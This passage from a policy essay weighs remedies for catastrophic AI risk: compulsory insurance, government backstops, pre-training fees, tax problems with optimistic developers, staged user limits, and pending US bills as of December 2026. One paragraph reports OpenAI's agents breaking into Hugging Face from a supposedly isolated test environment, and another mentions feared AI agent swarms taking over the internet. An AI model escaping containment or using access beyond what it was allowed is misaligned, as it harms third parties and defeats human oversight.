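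Trout proposes a system modeled on American nuclear power, where operators must carry insurance and help pay for one another's accidents. Developers would be solely liable for harm, regardless of fault, because they can prevent it most cheaply. Trout favors a single specialist insurer covering a few developers, because competing insurers may underprice risks to win business. Ideally it would be a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Developers could not insure themselves through a subsidiary, since that would only move money around within one company.

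Compulsory insurance can backfire, as Steven Shavell showed in 2005. If insurers can see how careful their customers are, requiring cover improves care. If they cannot, it makes people less careful. Shavell's earlier example of a person who might cause $100,000 of harm, and can cut the risk from 10% to 5% with $2,000 worth of effort, shows how. Under strict liability, the results are:

| Injurer's assets | No insurance | Full cover, insurer sees the precaution | Full cover, insurer cannot see it |
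|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | skips it | takes it | skips it |
| $50,000 | takes it | takes it | skips it |

If the insurer can see the precaution, the fair premium drops from $10,000 to $5,000, which makes $2,000 of effort worthwhile for anyone. If it can't, careful and careless customers pay the same premium, so the person with $50,000 loses the reason to be careful that he had before he was insured. A policy that paid only after he had lost his own $50,000 would preserve that reason, as Friedman's deductible does.

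Critics of "regulation by insurance" doubt that insurers would learn much about the risks they cover. Trout collects their examples, including insurers that failed to control moral hazard and some that encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information instead of reducing danger. AI is hard to insure because safety tests have become less reliable and there are no past AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

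Another difficulty is the size of liability policies, which Weil understands currently top out at around $10 billion. If a developer worth $500 billion bought such a policy, the insurer would be paying for damage that the developer could have paid for itself, and a $5 trillion disaster would still leave $4.5 trillion uncovered. The policy might be useful for the inspections that come with it, but it would barely change what victims could collect. Weil would presume that larger losses are uninsurable unless a developer showed otherwise by finding more cover. Risk above the insurable level would count toward punitive damages.

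### The government as insurer

Only a government could cover losses in the trillions, and it may end up doing so even without a formal insurance scheme. Trout points out in a 2024 paper that a government cannot credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry fail. It is therefore already an unpaid insurer, and a formal scheme would at least let it charge for the coverage.

A badly priced backstop would recreate the savings and loan problem. Suppose the government paid for all damage above $10 billion in return for a flat fee. The $500 billion developer would then lose $10 billion, rather than everything, in a $5 trillion accident. Cutting the risk of that accident from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $50 million to the developer, down from $2.5 billion without the backstop.

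The government set each nuclear plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully.

Trout instead proposes a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts and developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be surprisingly common, which rewards honesty as long as most others answer honestly too. Independent experts would greatly outnumber developers, who have a reason to play down the risk. The fees would fund safety research.

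A fee paid before training has two advantages over damages. The developer would pay in advance, so it would not matter whether anyone survived to sue. The fee would also reflect other people's estimate of the danger, so an optimistic developer could not ignore it. But the fee soon becomes too large to pay as the estimated risk rises. At $10 million a life, the fee for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be $80 billion. For a 1% risk it would be $800 trillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year, which would effectively ban the training.

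Trout recommends basing the fee on effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. This would repeat part of the nuclear mistake unless the government also set individual fees, an option Trout considers. Without individual fees, a developer that made its own model safer would save money only if the experts concluded that all models of that size had become safer.

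### Why taxes fail with optimists

Fees and damages both leave the decision to the developer. Guerreiro and colleagues asked whether this approach works when developers think AI is safer than the regulator does and the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs.

A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs works like perfect strict liability. Suppose a launch would earn the developer $100 billion and might do $1 trillion of damage. The regulator puts the chance of that damage at 20%, and so expects $200 billion of harm. The developer sincerely puts it at 5%. It expects to pay $50 billion in tax, so it launches, even though it would have to pay for all the damage. If it could pay only $500 billion, it would expect to pay just $25 billion.

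The regulator could instead charge the expected $200 billion in advance. No developer would then launch for $100 billion of revenue, whatever it believed about the risk. But the regulator may want a limited trial, not a ban, to learn how dangerous the model is. A developer that expects the trial to show the model is safe gains more from it than the regulator thinks it should, so it tests on too many people.

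The number of excess testers depends on how much a larger trial raises the chance of learning something. If quadrupling the number of testers doubles that chance, a developer that expects the results to be worth three times as much as the regulator does would recruit nine times as many testers as the regulator would want, even if it pays for the harm the regulator expects. To prevent this, the regulator would have to tax optimistic developers more heavily, but it cannot tell which ones are optimistic, and every developer would claim to be pessimistic to get the lower rate.

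Guerreiro and colleagues propose regulating the number of users directly, in two stages. First, the regulator either permits a full release or sets a maximum number of testers. After the trial, it uses the results to either approve the model for everyone or order the developer to withdraw it. An optimistic developer cannot exceed the limit, so its private view of the risk no longer matters. The rule also works when a developer cannot pay for all the harm, because it does not rely on collecting money afterwards.

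The result is limited because the model has only one developer, which leaves out races, and because efficiency is measured by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule will keep a good product off the market, and the outcome will still count as efficient. The trial also has to be a safe way to learn, which it would not be if one tester could start a pandemic or if the danger arose before any trial. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from what was supposed to be an isolated test environment, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports, so a rule that applied only to public releases would have taken effect too late to prevent the break-in.

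Regulatory approval and liability can support each other if developers remain liable after approval. American courts usually treat obeying safety regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. But judges sometimes decide that a regulatory scheme has replaced the right to sue, and Weil wants any new AI law to rule that out explicitly. Developers who would still have to pay for harm from dangers the regulator missed have a reason to look for those dangers.

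### The law in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these remedies by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards before internal or public use |
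| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the remedies in this section. It combines prior approval with liability for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. It would let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months, which is longer than the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

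None of the three would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's own draft would override some of them, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Even without such a law, the government has been blocking models. CNA reports that it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising what the Trump administration does now. The White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. California sued OpenAI in November over the break-in at Hugging Face, asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from those practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

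### Which remedy fits which cause

The remedies differ most in how they deal with optimism and races:

| Remedy | Capped liability | Untraceable harm | Racing | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | Helps, up to the developer's assets | No help | Makes launching costlier than waiting | No help, since an optimist expects no accident |
| Rivals pay the excess | Helps, up to the industry's assets | No help | Favours joint limits, weakens lone restraint | Worried rivals may restrain an optimist |
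| Deposit, lost on an uncertified launch | Helps, up to the sum posted | Needs no proof of harm | Makes going first costlier | Replaces the developer's judgement with the certifier's |
| Sharing the prize | No help | No help | Removes much of the reason to go first | No help |
| Strict liability and easier proof | No help | Helps if victims can identify the model | Makes launching costlier than waiting | No help |
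| Compulsory insurance | Helps if cover starts where assets end | No help | Little effect | Helps if the insurer sets the price on its own estimate |
| Government fee before training | Helps | Needs no proof of harm | Makes racing costlier | Helps if the experts are right |
| Prior approval | Helps | Needs no proof of harm | Binds all developers under the same regulator | Helps if the regulator is right |

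Prior approval helps with all four causes, but it relies on a regulator to judge the danger, and the regulator may know less than the developer. It also binds only domestic companies. If a developer is racing a foreign rival, the pressure to compete remains and may lead the government to approve more than it otherwise would.
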